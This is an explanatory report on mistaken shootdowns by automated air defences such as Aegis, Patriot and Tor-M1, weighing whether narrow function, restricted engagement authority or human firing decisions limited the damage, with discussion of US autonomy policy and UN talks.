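# Mistaken shootdowns by automated air defences, and what limited the damage

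## How automated air defences decide to fire

Automated air defence systems use radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, judge which are dangerous and shoot those down. Armies and navies have fielded them since the 1980s, chiefly because some missiles arrive before people can organise a response. They are among the few weapons in service that can select and fire at a target without anyone pressing a button. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, counts two of them, the Aegis system on American warships and the US Army's Patriot, among the US military's early uses of narrow artificial intelligence, meaning software that pursues a limited set of goals.

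Crews and machines together have sometimes shot down aircraft that nobody meant to hit. Four cases form the core of the record.

| Date | System | Aircraft | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Aegis, on the US cruiser Vincennes | Iran Air flight 655, an airliner | 290 |
| 23 March 2003 | US Patriot battery | British Tornado jet | 2 |
| 2 April 2003 | US Patriot battery | US Navy F/A-18 jet | 1 |
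| 8 January 2020 | Iranian Tor-M1 unit | Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, an airliner | 176 |

Only the two losses of 2003 were fratricides, meaning attacks by armed forces on their own side or an ally's. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, lists one more fratricide incident involving Patriot in that war, but there a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The airliners were civilian, so their losses are called mistaken shootdowns. This report covers both because the errors were of the same kind. In each case, a radar detected an aircraft, the crew or the computer misidentified it, and a missile was fired. The airliners also account for 466 of the 469 deaths.

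Each of the four mistakes destroyed one aircraft, and people disagree about why the damage was limited to that. Some credit the narrow job these machines do, while others credit the limits on who may fire and the people who make the decision. A more sceptical group holds that human control was largely nominal, with someone sitting at the console while the machine ran. To judge between these views, readers need to know what happens between the first radar echo and the explosion, and whether a person or a machine does each step.

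### One engagement from start to finish

The U.S. Army's field manual (2020) divides the response to an aircraft into six actions: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other American services use different words for much the same sequence.

Detection begins with a radar echo, which reveals very little on its own and may not come from anything in the air. Montgomery points out that a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can make a radar report contacts that do not exist, or miss ones that do. When further echoes line up, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and height, together with a label. From then on, the operator sees the track as a symbol on a screen, and the computer calculates with its numbers. If the track is wrong, or has no object behind it, the error carries into most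 of the later steps.

Classification means judging what kind of object the track represents. A ballistic missile burns its motor early and then falls along an arc, so its speed and path differ sharply from those of an aircraft in level flight. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions to attack the air defence unit itself, flies fast towards the radar. Patriot's computer compares each track's speed and height with such profiles and shows the operators a label.

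Air defences usually use IFF, short for identification friend or foe, to work out whose aircraft they have detected. The ship or ground station transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft answers it. Mode II is for military aircraft. Airliners answer in Mode III, which air traffic controllers use to follow them, but military aircraft can answer in it too. Mode IV is an encrypted military mode that an enemy should find hard to fake.

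Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems are much better at identifying friendly aircraft than hostile ones. A correct encrypted answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly transponder may have failed or may be using the wrong code. Even so, the U.S. Army rules allow crews to declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or does not give an appropriate friendly code.

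The Defense Science Board reported that Mode IV "performed very poorly" in Iraq in 2003, and that training exercises had already shown the weakness. The Board also explained why rare failures matter. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there were millions of occasions when a Patriot radar might have had a friendly aircraft in view. Even a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each time would still occur several times in such a war.

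When crews lack direct evidence of an aircraft's identity, they rely on procedure. Planners set routes, heights, headings and times for friendly aircraft, and an aircraft that follows them is somewhat less likely to be fired on. The Board wanted safe return corridors for coalition aircraft for this reason.

The rules for ballistic missiles are different. These missiles carry no transponder and follow a distinctive path, so the Army's manual bases the rules on trajectory and generally treats such a missile as hostile. Once the computer or the crew has labelled a track as a ballistic missile, that label largely determines whether the track is identified as friendly or hostile.

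Next the computer projects the tracked object's path, estimates what the object will hit and when, and assigns a launcher to it. Depending on the mode, either a person or the computer then decides whether to fire.

The Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes how a Patriot battery launches and guides a missile. The control computer sends a launch command by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar detects the missile as it leaves, and a two-way data link opens between the missile and the ground. The computer steers the missile near the target, where the missile's own seeker locks on and sends the signals it receives back over the link. A fuse then sets off the warhead close to the target. The newer PAC-3 missile has a highly accurate seeker and destroys its target by hitting it.

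A Patriot operator can still abort a missile after launch, according to the decision cycle laid out in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires the crew to stop missiles already in flight from intercepting, if technically possible. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles in flight continue. An officer who spots a mistake after launch therefore needs to order "hold fire" before the missile reaches its target.

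Last, the crew or the system assesses the result. With "shoot-look-shoot", a second missile is fired only if the first has failed. In a salvo, two missiles leave different launchers almost together, so the second is fired before anyone can assess the first.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The radar, computer and screens are the same in both modes. If operators hesitate, or have not yet understood the display, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

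Here, a human firing decision means a person's choice to fire at a particular track. Switching on automatic mode beforehand is also a human choice, and so, in a way, is failing to stop the system from firing, but neither counts because the person hasn't chosen a particular track to destroy.

The automatic arrangement, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, is usually called supervisory control. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of watching because they must stay alert for long stretches when nothing happens. He also faults the design of Patriot's automatic mode, which was adapted from an earlier system against nuclear missiles. In his account, it was mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator could influence the engagement. One way to intervene is the "engage hold" order in the Army's 2020 manual. An operator who suspects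 a particular track can use it to block automatic engagement of that track while the rest of the system stays in automatic, but the order doesn't help if nobody suspects the track.

The mode can differ by type of target. Hawley describes Patriot batteries running in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles in particular. In that setting, the label on a track identifies the target and also determines whether a person has to approve the shot.

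Ballistic missiles are the main reason for having an automatic mode. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a total flight time of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for the shorter-range Al Samoud. Defenders have much less time than that, because they cannot act until a sensor has detected the missile and the computer has a steady track, and the interceptor needs time to climb. Coalition commanders in 2003 also wanted to hit missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, so the deadline for launching an interceptor came sooner.

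Case-by-case approval has to happen in the time left before the missile arrives. The battery reports the track to its battalion, the battalion passes it to the headquarters with the authority to approve firing, and an officer there considers it and sends back an answer. Hawley judges that the time is often too short for this to be practical, and that the details of such an engagement are too complex for a person to handle directly. Several missiles arriving at once would make the delay worse, because the same few people would have to consider every request.

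Aircraft are harder to tell apart and usually leave more time to decide whether to fire. Hawley's early studies of Patriot supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable for engaging aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

Another argument compares how many people each possible error could kill. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, failing to launch could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If those numbers are right, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. But the lower figure holds only for a military aircraft with a small crew. When airliners are in range, a false alarm can kill hundreds, so the case for firing before checking is much weaker.

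### Who may permit a shot

Engagement authority is the right to order or permit firing, including limits on which targets a unit may engage and whose approval it needs. Unlike the mode, which is a setting on a machine, this authority is a matter of command, so someone can change it without touching the equipment. It has three parts, which are easy to confuse.

The decision to fire depends partly on the role that commanders assign to the unit. Patriot can shoot at aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, but the Defense Science Board reported that its job in the 2003 Iraq war was to defend against ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned air defence role.

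The U.S. Army manual requires commanders at every level to protect their forces when they come under air or missile attack, whatever other restrictions apply. The scope of this right of self-defence depends on the orders in force. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, it may or may not include defending others. For Patriot units in 2003, it covered anti-radiation missiles, so a unit without general permission to fire at aircraft still had standing permission to fire at a fast object that seemed to be heading for its radar.

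Finally, the unit may need permission to fire from a headquarters. In American practice, the authority to fire starts with the commander of the whole joint force, who may delegate it. An area air defence commander, usually the officer in charge of the air forces in the theatre, writes the rules of engagement and controls the firing, even when the missiles belong to the Army. The authority can be delegated further, to a region, sector, battalion, battery or single team, and the level can differ by target. A short-range team may decide for itself whether to fire at a small drone, but a Patriot unit typically waits for an order over voice and data links before firing at an aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still kept the authority for every Patriot shot.

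Commanders control when units may fire by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, which includes unknown tracks that "weapons tight" would protect.

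The manual also uses the term "autonomous operations", which is unrelated to automatic mode. It refers to a unit that has lost all contact with higher headquarters, so its commander takes full responsibility for firing within the existing rules and the last orders received. A person can still approve every shot in such a unit, and automatic mode can be used even when contact with headquarters is perfect.

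All these permissions depend on how a track is labelled. A crew ordered not to fire at aircraft will, in practice, hold fire on tracks it believes are aircraft. If an aircraft's track carries some other label, the crew may follow the order and still hit the aircraft.

### Aegis, Patriot and Tor-M1

Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), an official fact file, describes it as designed to cover everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets. The crew shapes the system's behaviour in advance by writing what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which are if-then rules about a track's position, course, speed, identity, IFF (identification friend or foe) response and category. For example, a rule might be roughly that if an airborne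 track is inbound, low and very fast, and returns no friendly IFF response, the system treats it as a threat.

Aegis can choose a weapon and launch it with nobody involved, but the Navy does not normally allow this. Montgomery, a naval officer who interviewed Aegis operators, reports that crews deliberately require a human step before firing. They write it into the doctrine statements and back it up with a keyed switch that disables the launchers. The operators regarded the decision to fire as the captain's. They also distrusted the system, partly because they did not fully understand how their own doctrine statements interacted.

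Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. A battery has one radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter and up to eight launchers. The system searches for objects, tracks and classifies them, proposes an identity for each, picks a launcher and guides the missile. The crew sets the modes, checks the classifications and proposed identities if it has the time and the training, and authorises or stops engagements. A tactical director and an assistant in a battalion control station, one level above the battery, watch several batteries and pass on orders.

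The Tor-M1 is a Russian-made short-range system with a reach of about 12 kilometres. A single tracked vehicle carries its search radar, tracking radar and eight missiles. The computer detects and tracks aircraft and ranks them by the threat they seem to pose, while the crew judges what the target is, selects it and launches. A Tor-M1 can work in a network, under a command post with a wider view of the airspace. When it works alone, the few people in the vehicle have only their own radar and any information they receive by radio.

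### Five things that could limit the damage

Several things might stop one mistaken shot from leading to more. They often operate together, so it is easy to credit one with an effect that another caused.

Automated air defences are designed only to detect, track and shoot at objects in the air. A Patriot battery cannot take up a new kind of task or drive itself to another airport. The design determines what the system can shoot at, but not how many times it fires.

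Engagement authority restricts a system from outside, through orders about what it may engage. The Patriots of 2003 could engage aircraft, but their orders gave them no general role in doing so. If such orders limit the damage, the same system should be more dangerous under looser ones, even with the same hardware and software.

When a person controls firing, they decide on one track at a time, so after firing on one they can still decline to fire on the next. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator vetoes it, which protects an aircraft only if the operator doubts the system's decision in time to stop it.

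Physical limits also restrict how many aircraft a battery can shoot down, whatever anyone intends. A Tor-M1 vehicle has eight missiles ready. A full Patriot battery has 32 of the older PAC-2 type, four on each of eight launchers, or 128 missiles if every launcher carries PAC-3s. If the battery fires two missiles at each target, 32 are enough for 16 targets. The number it can shoot down also depends on how many aircraft are within range and inside the radar's coverage, which for Patriot is a sector of the sky and not the full circle.

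Correction by others means that somebody outside the firing unit notices the error and acts on it. A headquarters may order "hold fire" or take a battery out of action, or air traffic controllers may reroute the next flight. Unlike engagement authority, which sets limits before anyone fires, correction depends on someone learning that a shot was wrong before the next one is fired. That requires working communications and a shared picture of the sky. The Defense Science Board found both inadequate in Iraq, where a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

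## The view that narrow function kept the damage small

The simplest explanation for the limited damage is that an air defence system performs only one function. If a Patriot battery misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile, the worst it can do is launch at the jet. It can't change its objective, copy itself to another battery or search for targets on the ground, so the mistake may destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard but won't destroy a city.

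The best argument for this view is that a narrow function still limits the damage when crews misread orders, radios fail, or a tired operator approves a shot that a rested one might refuse. A Tor-M1 can't hit an aircraft 50 kilometres away, however badly its crew performs. The limit comes from the hardware and from the tasks the engineers wrote software for, so it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

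If a computer that controls only a launcher wrongly concludes that an enemy attack has begun, it may fire at the track that led to that conclusion. A more general system that can also write orders, move supplies and contact other units could, after the same mistake, cause trouble in many places at once, including kinds of trouble its designers never considered.

### Aguirre's three properties

Some proposals for regulating AI also depend on this reasoning. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases one on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the most acute dangers come from systems with a high degree of all three. He wants governments to stop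 companies from building such systems until someone can show that people can control them. He considers systems that lack one of the properties more manageable, and those that lack two more manageable still.

Part of Aguirre's case is that the scope and behaviour of narrow AI, like those of ordinary software, are predictable even when its results are not. A top chess program makes moves that no person could foresee, yet it "will not generally do anything but play chess". With general-purpose AI, scope, behaviour and results can all surprise the people who built it. By the same logic, a Patriot crew can be sure that the battery will only engage things in the air, and still be unable to say which one it will engage next.

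Aguirre would write the distinction into law through liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would answer for any harm even if no one proved fault. Other developers could claim a "safe harbor" and face only ordinary, fault-based liability. A system can qualify by being narrow, which Aguirre defines as "having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. Under his plan, "a narrow and autonomous system like a self-driving car" would remain "subject to the significant regulation it already is, but not enhanced liability".

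That burden is lighter but still substantial. Aguirre warns that calling a system a tool doesn't make it safe, only "not inherently unsafe" in the way that a chainsaw differs from a pet tiger. To claim the safe harbor, a developer would need an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system qualifies. Where a system acts by itself, Aguirre also wants guarantees that limit what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, with a reason to believe the number. For an air defence battery, this might be the probability of firing on a friendly or civilian aircraft each time one flies through its coverage.

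His safety rules also tighten as a system gains more of the three properties. A system strong in one could be trained without permission, though national authorities might ask for a safety case before use. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register with a national authority, show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and submit to independent audits.

Applying this scheme to Aegis or Patriot is an inference from Aguirre's definitions, and partly an analogy, because he defines AI as systems that learn from data, whereas Aegis follows if-then rules that its crew writes. On this reading, both systems have low generality. Their autonomy is high, because Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to. Patriot qualifies even in semi-automatic mode,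 because the crew can switch it to automatic.

Patriot's intelligence is harder to score. Aguirre asks whether a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Patriot is far better than any human gunner at hitting an incoming missile, but Hawley found that its software handled unusual or ambiguous aircraft badly. If the best task is what counts, Patriot is strong in two properties and belongs in the tier that requires registration, a safety case and independent audits. Aguirre's scheme, accepted in full, would therefore not justify leaving Patriot lightly supervised.

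### How governments use the record

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. States that oppose new restrictions can cite automated air defences as a precedent, because armed forces have long relied on them.

In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. It wrote the definition with existing weapons in mind, giving as examples Aegis and Phalanx (a gun system that defends ships at close range), which "have been employed for decades without controversy". It also cited the long use of Aegis and Patriot as evidence that the laws of war permit weapons of this type. It added that less human involvement may be more appropriate in some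 defensive systems, such as Patriot, because the machine can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a person could.

The Russian Federation made a similar argument in its 2024 submission, but without naming air defences. It objected to putting existing highly automated systems in a special category for immediate bans, saying that their automation helps them discriminate between targets and hit them accurately. In an earlier working paper, the Russian Federation (2018) had argued that such systems shouldn't count as lethal autonomous weapons.

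"Without controversy" is a strange description of Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes when it destroyed an airliner. The Pentagon has a term, "unintended engagement", that covers accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces. American officials could reply that the disputes over the Vincennes and Patriot concerned particular crews and faults, and that few people questioned whether the weapons were lawful. Elsewhere the submission contains the narrower claim that states have used such weapons "without legal controversy". But legal acceptance is little evidence of safety, because a lawful weapon can still hit the wrong aircraft.

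The decades of use are also weaker evidence about machines than they appear, because the US Navy doesn't normally let Aegis fire without a human step, so most of its record is of machines and crews working together. The American submission makes a related distinction between control and judgment. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button whenever the system recommends a strike exercises little judgment over the use of force. Years of safe operation could therefore be due to careful crews, reliable machines or a shortage of situations that would have tested either.

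The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft rules under which the lawfulness of relying on an autonomous function may depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Automatic fire meets those criteria well when used against ballistic missiles, but much less well against aircraft.

The precedent has already shaped the talks. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, notes that the talks exclude existing weapons, so states regard any ban as preemptive. The UN expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit that description, although the draft leaves open whether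 to exclude certain types of system.

It is still unclear whether binding rules will follow. Russia and the United States have opposed them, arguing that existing law is enough, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's own organisation, called the result an "empty agreement". The institute is pressing for new rules on autonomous weapons even though many such weapons would count as narrow under Aguirre's definition.

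### The kind of harm and the amount of harm

The statement that narrow function kept the damage small can mean two things. The weak claim is that a narrow function limits the kind of harm a system can do, and the strong claim is that it also limits the amount.

The weak claim is nearly true by design, and the four shootdowns fit it. A government might retaliate for the loss of an airliner, and the retaliation could kill more people than the original mistake, but people would make that choice, so it would not be a new activity of the air defence system. Aguirre's scheme supports the claim because he worries mainly about capable machines that act outside their makers' control and expectations.

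It gives much less support to the strong claim. In a footnote, Aguirre writes that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter scrutiny "even if narrow and passive". A system with a single job can do enormous harm if the job is dangerous enough, so the amount of harm depends on the job and how often the system gets it wrong.

An air defence system's narrow function limits the kind of harm it can do, but the total harm can still be large. A full Patriot battery carries enough PAC-2 missiles for 16 targets. If all 16 were airliners carrying as many people as flight PS752, a rough calculation puts the deaths at 2,816. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides also give a toll in the thousands for failing to stop a missile. Such a sequence of shootdowns is very unlikely, but it is within the battery's designed function. That function rules out a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, but it doesn't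 rule out harm much worse than the loss of one aircraft.

So the strong claim needs a reason why a machine that has made one mistake wouldn't make another. The most promising reason is that its criteria for firing are specific. A friendly aircraft draws fire only if it resembles an incoming missile, or fails to identify itself while appearing to attack, and most aircraft do neither. If misidentifications are rare and independent, a second one soon after the first is improbable. For example, if each passing aircraft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misidentified, the chance of at least one more mistake among the next ten is about 1 percent.

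Errors can also share a cause. If somebody loads the wrong code into a battery's IFF equipment, no friendly aircraft will give a valid answer. If each one then has an even chance of meeting the remaining criteria for firing, the chance of at least one more mistake among the next ten aircraft is 99.9 percent. The system's job is equally narrow in both examples, but here the fault affects all tracks instead of one, a difference the strong claim doesn't cover.

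Narrowness may even make the first mistake more likely. Aguirre observes that although driving is nominally a narrow task, a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough for such a safety-critical job. Identifying aircraft is similar. Someone who knows the airline timetable, or has heard the pilot talking to air traffic control, can recognise an airliner even if its speed and height alone would look suspicious. A system without that knowledge can do fewer things, but it also has less information to help it avoid doing the wrong one.

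Evidence could contradict the strong claim. If narrow function limits the amount of harm, the damage should stay small even when a system in automatic mode needs no operator approval and has wide authority to fire at aircraft. If only the weak claim is true, losses should rise as those restraints are removed, at least while there are aircraft in range and missiles left to fire. Incidents of fully automatic fire come closest to testing this.

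The loss of one aircraft per mistake doesn't show that narrow function limited the damage, because we would expect the same result if orders or crews had stopped the firing. The useful evidence is what happened in the minutes and hours after the first launch. If another aircraft met the criteria for firing and an operator held back, then the operator limited the damage. If no other aircraft came within range, we can't tell whether the system would have fired again. Good evidence for the strong claim would be a battery that made one mistake in automatic mode, still had missiles and permission to fire at aircraft, and then let a stream of friendly aircraft pass without anyone intervening.

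## The view that restricted authority and human decisions kept it small

Commanders decide what an air defence battery may shoot at, a headquarters may keep the right to approve its shots, and an operator sits at the console. Another explanation for the limited damage is that the same machines would have killed more people without these arrangements.

Supporters of this view can point out that a Patriot battery that has just shot down a friendly jet can still shoot down other aircraft. If it then does not fire on another aircraft that meets its criteria for firing, the most likely reason is that someone gave an order or refused a shot.

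This view can be true even if people are poor at preventing the first mistake. Operators who miss a wrong label and approve a shot can still limit the damage if they realise their mistake before the next aircraft arrives.

### Damage before a person regains control

The most developed version of this view is in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the American rule on autonomous weapons, according to a speaker biography from The New York Times.

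Scharre treats a failure as a loss of effective control, in which the machine no longer behaves as its operator intended, whatever the cause. How much harm follows depends on what he calls damage potential, the damage a failing system could do "before a human operator could take corrective action". This depends mainly on how hazardous the task is in its setting and how much time passes between the failure and the correction. A self-driving car is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track, and a missile battery is likewise more dangerous beside an airline route than in an empty desert. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of firing, the number of munitions and the reach. He also wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of every copy of a system in use, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

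The time it takes to correct an error depends on how people control the machine. A human is "in the loop" in arrangements like Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and "on the loop" in those like its automatic mode. "Out of the loop" means nobody can watch and intervene in time. A crew can go from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without changing a setting if the machine acts faster than they can react. Scharre compares this to offering a steering wheel to an inattentive passenger at highway speed, which is "merely the illusion of control".

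To show what human control adds, he compares four weapons that attack radars and supposes that the same fault makes them all mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person authorises each launch at a particular target. The Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar and dives into it, can search for more than two and a half hours. Its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can destroy only one target. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. A remote controller must approve each strike by the first drone, and so can refuse the rest after one mistake. The second needs no approval and could keep firing until its missiles ran out.

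All four weapons have the same narrow job, so the comparison counts against the view that a narrow function limits the amount of harm. The two drones differ in whether a person approves each strike, and removing that approval raises the worst case from one wrong target to a full load of missiles. However, this is a thought experiment that assumes an alert and well-informed controller, and Scharre excludes "merely pro forma approval" in a footnote. His drone controller might also receive an image of the target and its surroundings, whereas a Patriot operator sees a symbol that the computer has already labelled.

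Scharre also argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas thousands of copies of a program can. This holds only if the people think independently. An Army investigation that he cites criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question", and crews who share that habit will tend to repeat the computer's mistakes.

He applies this argument to the Patriot incidents of 2003. He judges that human involvement kept them from "cascading into mass fratricide", because operators quickly regained control and halted the system. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18 loss was too rare to recur. The conditions behind the Tornado loss, a wrong classification as an anti-radiation missile combined with an IFF failure, could well have come up again. A day after the Tornado loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar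 and destroyed it. In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

This is decent evidence that more mistakes were coming, but weaker evidence that operators stopped them. The F-16 pilot ended that encounter from outside the battery, and the standby status that followed the Tornado loss was a general restriction, not an operator's refusal to fire at a particular track. Scharre's phrase "human involvement" covers both kinds of restraint.

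Scharre prefers the arrangement used by C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its software marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms that the target is a real projectile before the gun fires. Scharre likens the operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, who separates engagements so that a single fault doesn't affect them all. He accepts supervised automatic fire when attacks come too quickly for an operator to confirm each target, and says at least 30 countries can use it. But he warns that several mistaken engagements could then occur before anyone reacts.

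In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) asked whether giving targeting decisions to machines would save lives or lead to more accidents. He said that constant changes in the technology made this hard to answer.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy follows much of the same reasoning. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) replaced a version from 2012. The directive is an example of how a government divides control between orders and operators, but it can't explain the four shootdowns, since three happened before 2012 and an Iranian crew was responsible for the fourth.

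The central rule of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and it lays out how the services can get autonomous weapons approved. Many people nevertheless think the rule requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and experts keep citing a requirement "that doesn't even exist". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who made this mistake, attributing to the directive the position that an operator "has always been in the loop".

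A commander therefore exercises some judgment by choosing where to put a battery, what it may fire at and when to switch on automatic mode, even if nobody later selects a particular track. The directive also requires the services to test weapons under realistic conditions and train the operators. The display must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

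Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Missile defences can skip this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks" (those that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers), provided the targets are equipment and not people. By definition, the operator of such a weapon must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is close to Scharre's idea of damage potential. Patriot firing automatically at ballistic missiles seems to qualify for the exemption. Exempt weapons are still subject to the duties on testing, training and human judgment.

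The Department of Defense's 2012 exemption covered crewed installations and platforms. In 2016 Scharre took some comfort from the fact that crews were near enough to these defences to disable them by hand. The 2023 version also covers networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere and, as Breaking Defense pointed out, the defence of uncrewed vehicles, so the person who could disable the weapon may now be far away.

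The policy's drafters explain that minimising failure means reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than to zero, since a weapon that never fires would be perfectly safe but useless. Outsiders can't easily check what level the Pentagon accepts. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons the review process covers.

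The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it, and called for a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but Trump also asked for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and that people can monitor and correct. A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone approving individual shots, so the order does more to protect engagement authority than human firing decisions.

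Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week later that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. He also warned of a danger that would not appear in accident statistics. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into attacking the wrong people, so that host countries would restrict American bases or flights.

### Two explanations in one

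The term "human control" usually covers both limits on a system's authority and human decisions about firing. These need to be considered separately when explaining the shootdowns, because evidence can support one and count against the other.

Commanders set limits on a battery's role, targets and approval rules before anyone looks at a particular track. The human decision whether to fire comes later and applies to a single track. A battery can have either safeguard without the other. It can fire automatically under orders that permit only ballistic missiles as targets, or its crew can approve every shot by hand under "weapons free", the loosest control status.

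If restricted authority limited the damage, damage should grow as commanders delegate that authority. Even with the same battery, crew and mode, moving the right to approve shots from the theatre headquarters to the battalion, then to the battery, then to the crew should lead to more mistaken shootdowns, because at each step fewer people can refuse a shot and those who remain usually see less of the sky. Adding aircraft to the permitted targets should have a similar effect. Mistakes should also cluster where the orders leave gaps, such as the self-defence rule that let Patriot units fire at apparent anti-radiation missiles. New orders should stop the firing even when the crews would have continued, so the withdrawal of Patriot's authority in 2003 is an important test.

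A second approval helps only if the approver knows something the crew doesn't. An officer who receives only the battery's own identification of an aircraft will probably agree with it, but might recognise the aircraft if flight plans or a track from another radar were also available. Requiring approval should therefore help most where communications are good. Letting a battery decide for itself may add little risk of a mistaken shootdown if the battery is as isolated as some were in Iraq.

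Wartime records make it hard to measure how much restricted authority reduced mistaken shootdowns. Commanders tend to delegate authority to fire when they expect heavy attacks, which bring more tracks, more haste and more chances for error. A rise in mistaken shootdowns after delegation could therefore come from the attacks rather than the delegation. A fair comparison would need units that faced similar air activity under different orders.

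If human firing decisions limited the damage, there should be records of crews choosing not to engage tracks that the computer had labelled as threats and that they had permission to engage. Scharre gives an example of such restraint from the air war over Kosovo, although it involved an attack on a ground target. In April 1999 an American weapons officer was using a missile's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture grew clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer diverted the missile into a field. Air defence crews who see only symbols and numbers, however, have far less reason to doubt a target than an officer watching a camera picture.

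Operators' refusals to fire are also hard to count, because an aircraft that nobody fired at leaves no wreckage and seldom leads to an inquiry. The record therefore probably understates how many mistakes operators have prevented. A better measure would compare the rates of mistaken shots in automatic mode and in the mode that requires operators' approval, under the same orders. On this view, automatic mode should produce more mistaken shots and longer runs of them. If the two rates were equal, the operators' approval would be preventing few mistakes.

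People must also learn of the first mistake before it can make them careful. A crew that thinks it has destroyed a missile has good reason to fire at the next track that looks the same. Patriot has no sensors that could show it hit a friendly aircraft, as Scharre points out, so the crew has to find out from another source.

### Is a role just a narrower function?

Supporters of the narrow-function view can fairly object that commanders narrow Patriot's job when they assign it to ballistic missiles and give it no role against aircraft. If that assignment saved aircraft, the narrower job was the reason.

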